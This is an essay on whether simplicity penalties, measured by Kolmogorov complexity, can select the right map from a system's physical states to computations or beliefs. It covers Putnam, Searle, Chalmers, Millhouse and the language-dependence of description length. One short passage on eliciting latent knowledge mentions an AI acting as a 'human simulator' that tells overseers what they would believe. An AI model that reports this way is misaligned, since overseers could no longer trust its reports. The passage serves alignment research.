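# Complexity penalties on interpretation maps: can simplicity pick out the right correspondence between internal states and the world?

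## Why an unrestricted map can match anything to anything

An interpretation map is a function from the internal states of a system to what an observer takes those states to stand for. An engineer reads a temperature from the bend of a metal strip in a thermostat. A researcher reads a step in a calculation, or a belief that it is raining, from the activity of a brain or a neural network. Complexity penalties are rules for choosing among such maps by counting against those that need a long description, take a lot of computing to apply, or group together states that have little in common. People use these penalties because many absurd maps usually fit the same facts as the sensible one.

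Philosophers have tried complexity penalties in theories of what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. AI safety researchers have tried them on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its human overseers cannot see. Both groups start from the difficulty that an unrestricted map can match almost any system to almost anything.

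*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) considers an agent that changes its internal state in response to data from its surroundings. It defines an interpretation map as a function that takes each of the agent's physical states to a belief, meaning a probability distribution over some hidden fact about the world. The map must also meet a consistency condition. When an input changes the agent's state, the new state's belief must be the one obtained by updating the old belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence.

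One example from Virgo and colleagues is a machine that only counts two kinds of observation, say heads and tails. An observer can read its state as a belief about the coin's bias, which might lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or as a belief about which of two particular coins is in use. Suppose the machine has counted five heads and three tails. On the first reading, with every bias equally likely at the start, this state represents a 0.6 probability that the next toss lands heads. On the second, with even starting odds between a coin that lands heads two times in three and one that lands heads one time in three, it represents odds of four to one in favour of the coin that favours heads. Both readings follow Bayes' rule however long the tossing continues. Virgo and colleagues concluded that a system's dynamics alone cannot settle which interpretation is correct, though they left open the possibility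 that wider facts, such as what a designer intended, might.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) compares this question about beliefs to the older question of when a physical system computes. Philosophers working on the older question found out how much one can match when the choice of map is unrestricted.

### The simple mapping account

A physical system implements a computation when it really carries that computation out, as a laptop does when it sorts a list. The plainest theory of implementation goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) credits Peter Godfrey-Smith with its present name, the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, states it in two clauses. A physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if

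1. there is a way of grouping P's microphysical states into state-types, and a function f from those types to the states of M; and
2. whenever P is in a type that f sends to a state m₁, and the rules of M lead from m₁ to m₂, P goes on into a type that f sends to m₂.

The map groups physical states into types because a physical object has far more states than a program does. For example, a memory cell in a chip holds a 1 across a range of voltages, and all of those voltages belong to one type. The mapping account is attractive partly because it fits how computer scientists work. As Schweizer (2019) points out in *Computation in Physical Systems*, they describe ticket dispensers and traffic lights as automata whenever the description is useful. They do not inspect the wiring first.

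But neither clause limits how anyone groups the physical states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 degrees. A NOT gate is a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it alternates forever if each output becomes its next input. If we group T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so under the simple mapping account it implements the gate. Other groupings turn the same warming into a latch, which switches on once and stays on, or into a counter that cycles through three states.

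| Temperature of the rock | Read as a NOT gate | Read as a latch | Read as a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T+2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| T+3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The general recipe is a standard device from model theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures, where it goes by the name Push-Through. Take a set of physical state-types and a set of formal states with equally many members, and let g be the rule that gives each formal state its successor. Since the sets are the same size, some function f pairs them off one to one. Define a successor rule h for the physical types as follows:

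h(s) = s′ exactly when g(f(s)) = f(s′).

The physical types under h have exactly the same structure as the formal states under g, because h is g carried back along f. The only fact the recipe uses about the physical system is how many states it has, and Curtis-Trudel considers it a modest empirical assumption that any object has infinitely many microphysical states in any stretch of time.

Pairing things off by number does not ensure that a real rock follows the rule h, however, because its states might follow one another in a quite different order. For clause 2 to be true of the rock, the types have to be chosen based on what the rock does.

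### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one exposed to outside influences, as rocks are. A finite automaton is an abstract device with a finite list of states and a rule for passing from each to the next. Putnam began with automata that take no input.

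Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument, which rests on two physical principles. The first, the principle of noncyclical behaviour, is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep altering it. The second, the principle of continuity, is that the physical fields around the object vary without jumps. Putnam used this to argue that each state determines the next.

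Suppose we follow a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock occupies in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs. An automaton that alternates between A and B should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", then map a to A and b to B. Under this map, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. For any other automaton, we can write down the sequence of states it would go through and group the seven sets to match. Some critics complain that a and b change from minute to minute, but Chalmers calls this a misreading, because the clock times only pick out the sets, which stay fixed.

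Putnam's target was computational functionalism, the view that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. If every rock implements every automaton, then either rocks have minds or the view is wrong. He conceded that fewer systems implement a given automaton with inputs and outputs, since an observer cannot relabel those at will. But the observer can still relabel the internal states, so he argued that a system implements every automaton that shares its overt behaviour. A box that prints 0 whatever one types into it would also count as a box that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the charge against functionalism as a dilemma in which a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

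Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached much the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He thought the textbook definition of computation implies that every object has some description under which it is a digital computer, and that for every program there is some sufficiently complex object with a description under which it is running that program. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any program in the brain.

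He offered no proof. Schweizer reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996 and recognised it as essentially a variant of an objection that Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman argued that if we know only that *some* relation with a given structure holds among certain things, we know hardly more than how many things there are.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that includes causal relations among program states, could probably exclude the wall. But he saw a deeper problem that would remain, which is that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, and an observer has to assign them.

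Few philosophers now accept that everything computes everything, and Curtis-Trudel describes how accepting it would undermine computational explanation and prediction. We say that a laptop takes on the order of n² steps to sort n items because it runs selection sort, and that it would need only about n log n if it ran merge sort. If the laptop runs both, along with every other sorting method, we can no longer explain the number of steps this way. We also couldn't use a robot's pathfinding program to predict its route, since the robot would be running other programs that give different routes.

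### Asking about states that did not occur

Putnam considered only what the rock did on one occasion. Chalmers argued that an implementation must also satisfy conditionals about what would happen: if the system were in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps to B. The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it went through, because a cloud or a kick at 12:03 could have sent it into a state outside b. Putnam's argument that a determines b relies on information about the rock's surroundings during the following minute. Chalmers is surely right to disallow that, because fixing the surroundings in advance also fixes the outcome.

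Putnam's construction also fails because it matches only one run of the automaton, and a single run usually leaves some states unvisited. Suppose the automaton's table includes a rule leading from C to D, two states the run never visits. To implement the automaton, the rock must be such that it would pass from a C-state to a D-state, but the construction doesn't specify which rock states those are.

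This repair is much less demanding than it sounds, as Chalmers went on to prove. A clock is a part of a system that reliably runs through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has as many settings as one likes and stays wherever it is set. Most physical systems probably contain both, since even marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input, and satisfies all the conditionals.

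Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at step i and the dial is at setting j. The system reliably goes from [i, j] to [i+1, j]. Suppose an automaton has the rules A→B, B→A, C→D and D→A, and the dial in fact stands at 1. We map [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A, and continue alternating along the row. This row never reaches C or D, so we start another for dial setting 2, mapping [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to D, [3, 2] to A, [4, 2] to B, and so on. Every formal state then has physical states that map to it, and each of those physical states would lead to the right successor. An automaton with more unvisited states can be handled by adding rows. (The last tick of the clock has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states.) The dial never actually has to be set to 2, because the second row is needed only to make the conditional "if the system were in C, it would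 go to D" true.

Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each passes through an unbranching sequence of states that ends in a loop, as a clock does. Input makes the sequence branch. But a system that has a dial and keeps a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton with the right input-output behaviour, because each history of inputs puts it into a new state that the observer can label at will. The box that always prints 0 therefore becomes a prime-tester when a recorder and a dial are added to it.

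Chalmers eventually proposed requiring the states to have internal structure. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Absurd maps are still possible under this requirement, but only for enormous systems. Every component has to record the previous state of all the components, so a system with three components triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers concluded that absurd maps were no threat for physically possible systems, but it still bothered him that the definition allows such maps at all. He suggested also requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, to exclude false implementations that rely on a long list of unrelated mechanisms, but he left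 the exact wording to others.

Some philosophers doubt that unexercised possibilities should matter. In 1989 Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a system could change or remove the system's conscious experience. It seems odd that it could, yet blocking the connection changes which conditionals are true. Bishop argued against the appeal to counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. Schweizer objects to the causal side of the requirement. A person who follows a Turing machine's table with pencil and paper, turning 01100 into 01110 in six steps, has surely produced a genuine computation, but no sketch on the page causes the next one. I expect a defender would reply that the person is part of the system, since someone who knows the rules would have written something else if given a different tape.

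### The same freedom for words and beliefs

The same problem arises for language as for computation. Putnam proved, in the *Appendix* (2012 in its online edition) to an earlier book, that one can reassign what a language's predicates stand for and keep the same sentences true in every possible world.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within some desired range, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about those surroundings. The theorem covers a doorstop, which has only one relevant state. Its "belief" about the room therefore never changes, and they call this interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue.

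The consistency condition does rule out some interpretations. Virgo and colleagues showed in 2021 that a finite machine can have a non-trivial Bayesian interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible, so a large class of machines has only trivial ones. The condition therefore leaves less freedom in assigning beliefs to a machine than Putnam had in interpreting the rock, but most systems with one interpretation still have several.

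### Three tests for a restriction on maps

A gerrymandered map is one whose groupings somebody chose only to make the desired match come out true, like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". The intended map is the one that, by independent judgement, gives the right reading of the system, as when a calculator's designer meant a certain pattern of voltages to be the number 7. Any proposal for restricting maps then faces three tests:

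- Exclusion: does the restriction remove the gerrymandered maps?
- Uniqueness: does it leave one winner?
- Correctness: is the winner the intended map?

A restriction can rule out unwanted maps and still leave several acceptable ones. A single computer runs many programs at once, and Chalmers grants that most physical systems implement more than one automaton. *Computation Implementation Cognition* argues that the repaired theories also allow a system to implement several automata simultaneously. Chalmers does not think this makes computational descriptions vacuous, because whether each one fits is still an objective matter. But anyone who wants to know what a system believes, and not merely what an observer could consistently take it to believe, must still choose among the remaining maps.

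A rule can always pick exactly one map and still give us no reason to trust its choice. For example, we could write every map in a fixed notation and accept whichever comes first alphabetically. Simplicity is a more sensible basis for choosing, but it can also select a useless map. Every physical system implements the automaton that has a single state, under the map that sends everything to that state. It is hard to think of a simpler or less informative map. A rule that rewards simple maps, such as the criterion the philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed, therefore also needs some account of what the map has to achieve.

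The correct map is hardest to pick out when the alternative is also sensible. In eliciting latent knowledge, the intended map is a direct translator, which converts an AI's own picture of the world into human terms. The alternative is a human simulator, which works out what a human would believe on seeing the same evidence. Neither map is contrived, and they give the same answers wherever the humans' beliefs are right. If the human simulator is simpler, a complexity penalty will select it.

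## Penalising the length of the map's description

An engineer who builds a computer decides which voltages stand for which symbols, so the intended map exists before the machine runs. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) contrasts this with naturally occurring systems such as brains, which have no intended map. Researchers who study these systems have to supply one. A simple way to choose among the candidates is to write each map as a program and prefer the shortest.

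### Measuring a description

Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the description length of an object x, written K(x), as the length of the shortest program in a fixed universal programming language that prints x and then halts. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which is about as complex as the number 1,000,000. That number takes 20 binary digits, so the program needs 20 bits plus a fixed instruction to print 1s. A record of a million coin tosses nearly always needs about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

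No procedure computes K(x) for every string x, but K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. This upper bound is enough to assess how short a program for an absurd map can be. Such a program takes a physical state as input and prints the matching formal state.

### Real patterns and simple maps

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used description length to separate real patterns from merely apparent ones. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody ever finds that description. He wanted to defend the view that beliefs are real patterns in what people do, but he began with a much simpler case, six frames of 900 black or white dots. One program produced them all by drawing five black bars and adding random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule for the bars and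 then a list of the dots that break it. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots takes about 90 bits plus the short rule. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this method saves no bits, and by Dennett's standard no pattern is left.

Dennett also ruled out shortening the description by naming the six frames A to F and sending a single letter. A naming system has to cover every possible frame, and since there are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, a name can take as many as 900 bits. Similarly, Putnam gave the group "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" the one-letter name *a*, but the definition of *a* still counts towards the length of his map.

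The philosopher of physics David Wallace appealed to simple maps in defending the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the quantum state of the universe contains many worlds like ours. In 2012 he defined one theory as instantiating another, over some range of situations, if a "relatively simple" map turns histories that obey the first theory into histories that approximately obey the second (quoted in Franklin 2023, *Incoherent?*).

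Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of fluid. A full description of its 10²⁴ or so atoms takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, whereas a few smooth functions describe the fluid's density, pressure and temperature. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the map from atoms to fluid keeps only the largest-scale variations in the distribution of the atoms. Stating that rule takes a line or two, however many atoms the box holds.

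Franklin connects simple maps to the fact that most small details stop mattering at larger scales. Once we know how high a rubber ball bounced last time, knowing the exact arrangement of its molecules adds almost nothing to our prediction of the next bounce. We could not in general have picked out the bounce heights without a fairly simple map from molecules to heights. But Franklin also thinks instantiation is too easy to achieve. For example, ordinary classical mechanics instantiates a version of classical mechanics in which nothing may exceed 1,000 metres per second, but we should not conclude that the restricted theory's objects are a new kind of thing.

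Wallace does not say how simple a map has to be. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) notes that his definition puts no precise constraint on the map. Mulder's *The Classical Stance* (2024) adds that Wallace admitted the definition needed sharpening but did not sharpen it in later work.

### Millhouse's criterion

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, which first appeared online in 2017, replaced "relatively simple" with a number. Millhouse treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. The first, f, takes states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine M. The second, g, takes inputs to M to interventions on the physical system, so g might send the input "7" to the act of pressing the 7 key on a calculator. The pair must also preserve counterfactuals, so that whatever M would do, the physical system would do the counterpart. One way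 to write this condition is

f(next(s, g(x))) = δ(f(s), x).

Here next(s, g(x)) is the physical state that follows s under the intervention g(x), and δ is M's rule for getting the next state from a state and an input. Millhouse ranks the pairs that meet the condition by their Kolmogorov complexity, K(f, g).

The score has to include g because g could otherwise perform the whole computation. Suppose a lamp has a switch, and g maps every prime number to "switch on" and every other number to "switch off". The lamp then lights up for exactly the primes, but whoever applies g has to test whether each number is prime before touching the switch.

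Millhouse relates the criterion to algorithmic information distance, a measure of how much two strings differ. The distance is found by taking the shortest program that converts the strings in each direction and using the length of the longer one. An interpretation needs only one direction, since nobody expects to recover the position of every electron in a laptop from the program it is running.

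*Really Real Patterns* (2022) extends the approach from computations to patterns in general. According to a summary on Geometry Matters, maps are simpler when the physical states that share a label are similar to one another and different from the rest. In computer chips, for example, voltages near 0 usually count as low and voltages near 2 or 3 as high, as Curtis-Trudel describes. A cut-off between them takes very few bits to state, whereas a list assigning 0 or 1 at random to each of 3,000 millivolt levels would take about 3,000 bits.

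### What an absurd map costs

Putnam's map for the rock amounts to a lookup table that lists the formal state for each stretch of time. Suppose the rock contains something that works as a clock, such as its temperature as it warms, so that it is easy to identify which step the rock has reached. (Otherwise the map would have to describe the sets of physical states themselves, which would take far longer.) Naming one of m formal states takes log₂ m bits, so a table for T steps takes about T log₂ m bits. For 1,000 steps of a four-state machine, that is 2,000 bits, and a run twice as long needs twice as many. Curtis-Trudel compares choosing a labelling to fitting a curve, where extra terms can always make the curve pass through every point. The lookup table is like a curve with one term per point.

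These figures make the penalty look powerful, but nobody has to write out the table. The map can contain M's rules instead. It reads the clock, starts M in its first state, runs M for that many steps and reports the state that M has reached. A four-state machine without input has four rules, each of which names one of four successors, so the rules take eight bits and the starting state takes two more. The 2,000 bits shrink to ten, plus a fixed overhead for the instructions that read the clock and apply the rules. In general,

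K(clock-reading map) ≤ K(M) + c,

where K(M) is the length of the shortest description of M together with its starting state, and c is the overhead. The number of steps does not appear, because the clock supplies it. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes a similar point about a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex, in this sense, than the program that sets up the tournament. Running such a program may take an absurdly long time, but K ignores running time.

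Requiring the map to satisfy counterfactuals adds little to the length of its description. In Chalmers's system with a clock and a dial, the program that reads the clock can also use the dial's position to set M's starting state. If M takes inputs and the system records them, the program can run the recorded inputs through M's rules. These additions take a few lines, so the map's description is still only about K(M) long.

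Another way to try to shorten the map is to have it point to a region of Searle's wall whose molecules match the desired program by chance, but this saves almost nothing. A big enough wall will contain such a region. In random material, though, a given pattern of n bits turns up about once in every 2ⁿ places, and it takes about n bits to single out one place among 2ⁿ, so the region's address is about as long as the program.

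How much the penalty matters therefore depends on how complex M is. A small computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, whose rules and starting memory contents compress to, say, 40 kilobytes, is far more complex than the four-state machine. The last row of the table gives rough guesses for a map that reads the state directly from the hardware by specifying where the memory cells are and which voltages count as 1.

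| Map, for a run of 1,000 steps | Four-state machine | Small computer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,000 bits | about 524 million bits |
| Clock-reading map | 10 bits plus overhead | about 330,000 bits plus overhead |
| Direct reading of the hardware | a few hundred bits | perhaps 5,000 bits |

For the small computer, the direct map is more than 300,000 bits shorter than the clock-reading map. For the four-state machine, the clock-reading map is about as short as the direct one and may well be shorter, so the penalty doesn't prevent a rock from counting as a four-state machine. That may be tolerable, since a warming rock goes through a sequence of states much as a simple counter does. But Putnam's argument was about minds, and any automaton with a mind is presumably very complex. A map from a rock's states to the states of such an automaton would have to be about as long as a full description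 of the mind.

### Comparing the map with the machine

A long map is suspicious when it is long enough to contain the machine. If we know how the physical system behaves and we have the interpretation, we can work out M's rules by translating the system's behaviour into M's terms. So

K(M) ≤ K(system) + K(f, g) + c,

where K(system) is the length of the shortest description of the system's behaviour. It follows that the system must supply at least K(M) − K(f, g) bits of M's structure, give or take a constant. In the example of the small computer, M takes 330,000 bits and the direct map takes 5,000, so at least 325,000 bits have to come from the hardware. With the clock-reading map the difference is about zero, and the rock need not supply anything beyond a clock.

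An example in Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* shows why the comparison matters more than the length alone. Each weight in a set is twice as heavy as the last, so the position of a scale's pointer reveals which weights are on it. An observer maps the pointer's position to 1 if the weights spell out a prime number in binary, and to 0 otherwise. As a lookup table, this map takes 256 bits for eight weights and over a billion bits for thirty. But a program that tests for primes by trying every possible divisor takes only a few lines, however many weights there are. The observer can also reverse the meaning of any weight, so that its absence counts as a 1, which adds one bit per weight to the description. With the right choice of eight bits, the empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime. Written as a program, this map is short enough that a fixed limit on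 length might allow it. It is suspicious because a prime-tester is equally short, and Mallah's diagnosis is that the map is doing the computing.

Millhouse's criterion includes such a comparison. His *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) explains that the criterion discounts the length of an interpretation by the complexity of the machine. This also deals with the one-state automaton that every system implements. Its complexity, K(M), is close to zero, so even a very short map receives almost no discount.

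Millhouse concedes that he was vague about what K(M) is. This matters for software. A universal computer can have a short table of rules, and it is the program in its memory that makes it a word processor. If K(M) covers only the rules, a good map for a laptop may look long beside K(M). If K(M) also covers the starting contents of the memory, as it does in the calculations above, the laptop's map looks short, and the map that interprets a wall as a word processor is about as long as the word processor.

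The choice between maps can also depend on whether one divides by K(M) or subtracts it. Suppose one map of a system takes 100 bits and finds a machine of 300 bits, while another takes 10,000 bits and finds a machine of 20,000. The first map is better by ratio, since it is a third of its machine's length and the second is half. The second is better by difference, since it leaves 10,000 bits for the system to supply and the first leaves only 200. Both methods also give a high score to the unhelpful interpretation that the system computes only its own physics, because the map is then very short and the "machine" is as complex as the system. Franklin's remedy for instantiation that is too easy would exclude this case, because he requires higher-level behaviour to follow laws of a different form from the lower-level ones.

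Even a severe discount leaves the gerrymandered maps with some weight. Millhouse proposed that implementation comes in degrees, and he considered versions with a threshold but did not endorse them. On the graded view, Searle's wall does run WordStar, but only to a very slight degree. Reducing Suffering, a website that discusses which physical systems might be conscious, also suggests weighing interpretations instead of accepting or rejecting them, and it counts reliability and counterfactual robustness as well as simplicity.

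### Machines inside machines

Ordinary computers seem to be a counterexample to the idea that real implementations have simple maps. In software implementation, one machine implements another by running a program. Joslin argued in *Minds and Machines* in 2006 that common design features such as virtual memory make the maps in these cases complicated. Millhouse saw that this threatened both his own criterion and Wallace's, and replied in 2018.

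Virtual memory lets a program use addresses that do not correspond to fixed places in the hardware. The operating system divides the program's memory into pages, puts them wherever there is room, and may move some of them to disk and back while the program runs. Suppose a program uses 64 megabytes, in 4-kilobyte pages, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each of its 16,384 pages could be in any of about four million places, so a map that lists their locations needs 22 bits per page, or about 360,000 bits in total, and it gets longer whenever a page moves.

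Millhouse replied that Joslin overstates the complexity, and the way virtual memory works supports him. The computer has to find the right page every time the program reads its memory, so it keeps a list called the page table and updates it after every move. The map can include an instruction to consult the page table, much as the processor does. That instruction takes a few lines, however often the pages move.

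Millhouse also argued that these cases may give reasons to prefer simplicity to rival criteria. Chalmers's criterion, for instance, requires each component of a formal state to correspond to its own region of the physical system, but a program whose data move around the hardware has no such fixed regions.

Joslin's oddest case is a harmless worm, a program that moves from computer to computer, runs a few steps of a calculation of π on each one and carries the accumulated digits with it. Millhouse thinks his criterion gives the right result on each computer, because the worm is an ordinary program except that it moves. He is puzzled about what makes the steps on different computers parts of a single computation, a question he thought nobody writing on implementation had explored.

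Layers of software also make maps longer. Mallah expects implementation to obey the "simulation principle": if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements a second, then the physical system also implements the second. Under a simplicity criterion, the map for the second computation can be as long as both maps combined. If someone set a maximum length, each map in a stack of virtual machines could be short enough while the combined map was too long. Millhouse denies that simulating a machine is always enough to implement it. He warns that people who hope to upload a mind to a computer may need to check that the simulation meets any further conditions for implementation.

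His reply to Joslin ends with a new problem for simplicity-based criteria and a solution that he calls tentative. The lengths worked out above suggest a separate difficulty with small programs on big computers. Suppose a laptop runs a program that only steps through a four-state machine. The direct map has to locate the program, consult the page table, find the right variable and decode it, which might take several thousand bits. But the laptop also contains a clock, and the clock-reading map needs only ten bits plus its overhead, so the criterion is likely to select that map even though the laptop really is running the four-state machine. The discount can't make up the difference, because the direct map is far longer than the machine it finds.

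## Whether the shortest map is unique

In the laptop example, the clock-reading map was shorter than the direct map by perhaps a few thousand bits. That figure depends on the programming language we write the maps in. A rule that selects the shortest map picks out a single map only if changing the language doesn't change the ranking and no two maps tie for shortest.

### What a change of language can do

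We measure description length relative to a reference machine, which is a universal computer or programming language. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a version of the measure that suits interpretation maps. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y. The input y can be a record of a system's physical states, and x the matching record of formal states.

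The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two reference machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

and the same kind of bound holds for K(x | y). The reason is that each machine can run an interpreter for the other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of LISP and Python. If someone writes a Python interpreter in LISP, any Python program becomes a LISP program once we put the interpreter in front of it. The program grows by the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever the program prints. A LISP interpreter written in Python gives the other half of the bound.

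The theorem does not ensure that two languages rank maps in the same order. Suppose that in language U, the clock-reading map for a four-state machine takes 160 bits and the direct map takes 300. Language V has a built-in instruction for decoding voltages but none for reading a clock, so the clock-reading map takes 250 bits and the direct map takes 100. Neither length has changed by more than 200 bits, so the theorem holds with c = 200. But the clock-reading map is 140 bits shorter than the direct map in U and 150 bits longer in V.

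A ranking of two maps by length is sure to survive a change of language only if the gap between them exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters, because one map can shrink by up to the length of one interpreter while its rival grows by up to the length of the other. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) discusses how long interpreters are likely to be. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. On that view, the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens and colleagues suggest interpreter lengths of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, recalling that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers.

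Even if translating between languages takes 100,000 bits in each direction, changing the language cannot reverse a gap of more than 200,000 bits. The direct map of the small computer was about 325,000 bits shorter than the clock-reading map, so it will be shorter in any reasonable language. The reply that only large gaps matter therefore works against absurd maps onto complex machines. It does not help with simple machines, or with two sensible hypotheses about what a brain region computes, which are unlikely to differ by 200,000 bits.

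The reply also relies on the word "reasonable". In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller describes how to build a universal machine that favours any chosen object. For the small computer, we can build all 330,000 bits of the clock-reading map into the machine, which prints the map if its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. This absurd map now takes one bit and the direct map takes 5,001. The machine is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about 330,000.

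### Attempts to choose one machine

Several people have proposed specific machines. The mathematician Leonid Levin described one in 1977 and hoped that a version of it would differ from other natural choices by no more than several tens of bits. Gregory Chaitin used a version of LISP, and John Tromp used combinatory logic, a very sparse language whose universal program fits into 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues report that hardly anyone went on to use Levin's machine or Chaitin's. A small universal program is also no particular reason to think a language is the right one for describing maps from physical states to computations.

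Müller tried to derive the choice from the machines themselves. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The rigged machine can simulate an ordinary one if we add a single 1 to the start of each program, but an ordinary machine can simulate the rigged one only if we supply the whole built-in object. So he imagined a random walk among all universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

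Müller proved that there is no such pattern. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the walk passes from the *i*th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, and otherwise returns to an ordinary machine. Multiplying these probabilities shows that a walk starting at the first machine has about a 29% chance of following the chain forever.

Some smaller collections of machines do have a stable pattern, but someone has to choose the collection. If we apply the same reversible scrambling to the outputs of every machine in a suitable collection, we get another collection that is just as suitable. Müller interprets the scrambling as renaming the things that the outputs describe. For example, one person might record the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, and another might list the velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt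 to remove the dependence on a machine will run into this problem. The problem is especially awkward for interpretation maps, because we wanted to use the penalty to decide how to read physical states, but we have to decide how to write them down before we can apply it.

Fixing the language before anyone looks at the candidate maps would at least prevent cheating, which is otherwise easy. Bauwens and colleagues show how to make any chosen operation A nearly free. Starting from a machine U, define a new machine U′ by

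U′(1p) = U(p) and U′(0p) = A(U′(p)).

We can change a description language so that the single bit 1 means "apply A" and every old program starts with an extra 0. Applying A then takes one bit, and no object's shortest program gets more than one bit longer. A researcher who thinks that the firing rates of neurons matter could use this method to make the conversion to firing rates take one bit, and a rival could do the same for the timing of individual spikes. Agreeing on a language in advance prevents this and gives a definite ranking of maps, but ranking them alphabetically would also be definite, so definiteness doesn't show that the top-ranked map is the right one.

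### Exact ties

Some maps are equally short in any language that favors neither. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2–0.7 volts) or high (1.0–1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltages stand for 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1. If high voltages stand for 0 instead, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

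| Input voltages | Output voltage | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

One map is "1 if the voltage is above 0.85, otherwise 0", and the other is "0 if the voltage is above 0.85, otherwise 1". They have the same length because they use the same symbols in a different order. Millhouse's discount for the complexity of the machine does not distinguish them either, since the tables for AND and OR are mirror images. A particular language might make one map slightly shorter, but a language that inverts every output would make the other shorter by the same amount.

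Neither map is gerrymandered. Fresco and colleagues insist that the list of a system's physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis and can't be chosen at will, which rules out Putnam's trick with the rock. Under either reading, the gate also satisfies the conditionals about what would happen with other inputs. Curtis-Trudel notes that some early electronic computers used the reversed labels.

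Some functions stay the same when we swap 0 and 1 throughout. NOT is one. Another is the full adder, the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum together with the digit carried over. But such functions are rare. Fresco and colleagues prove that among functions of n binary inputs, the share that survives the swap is

2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) / 2^(2ⁿ).

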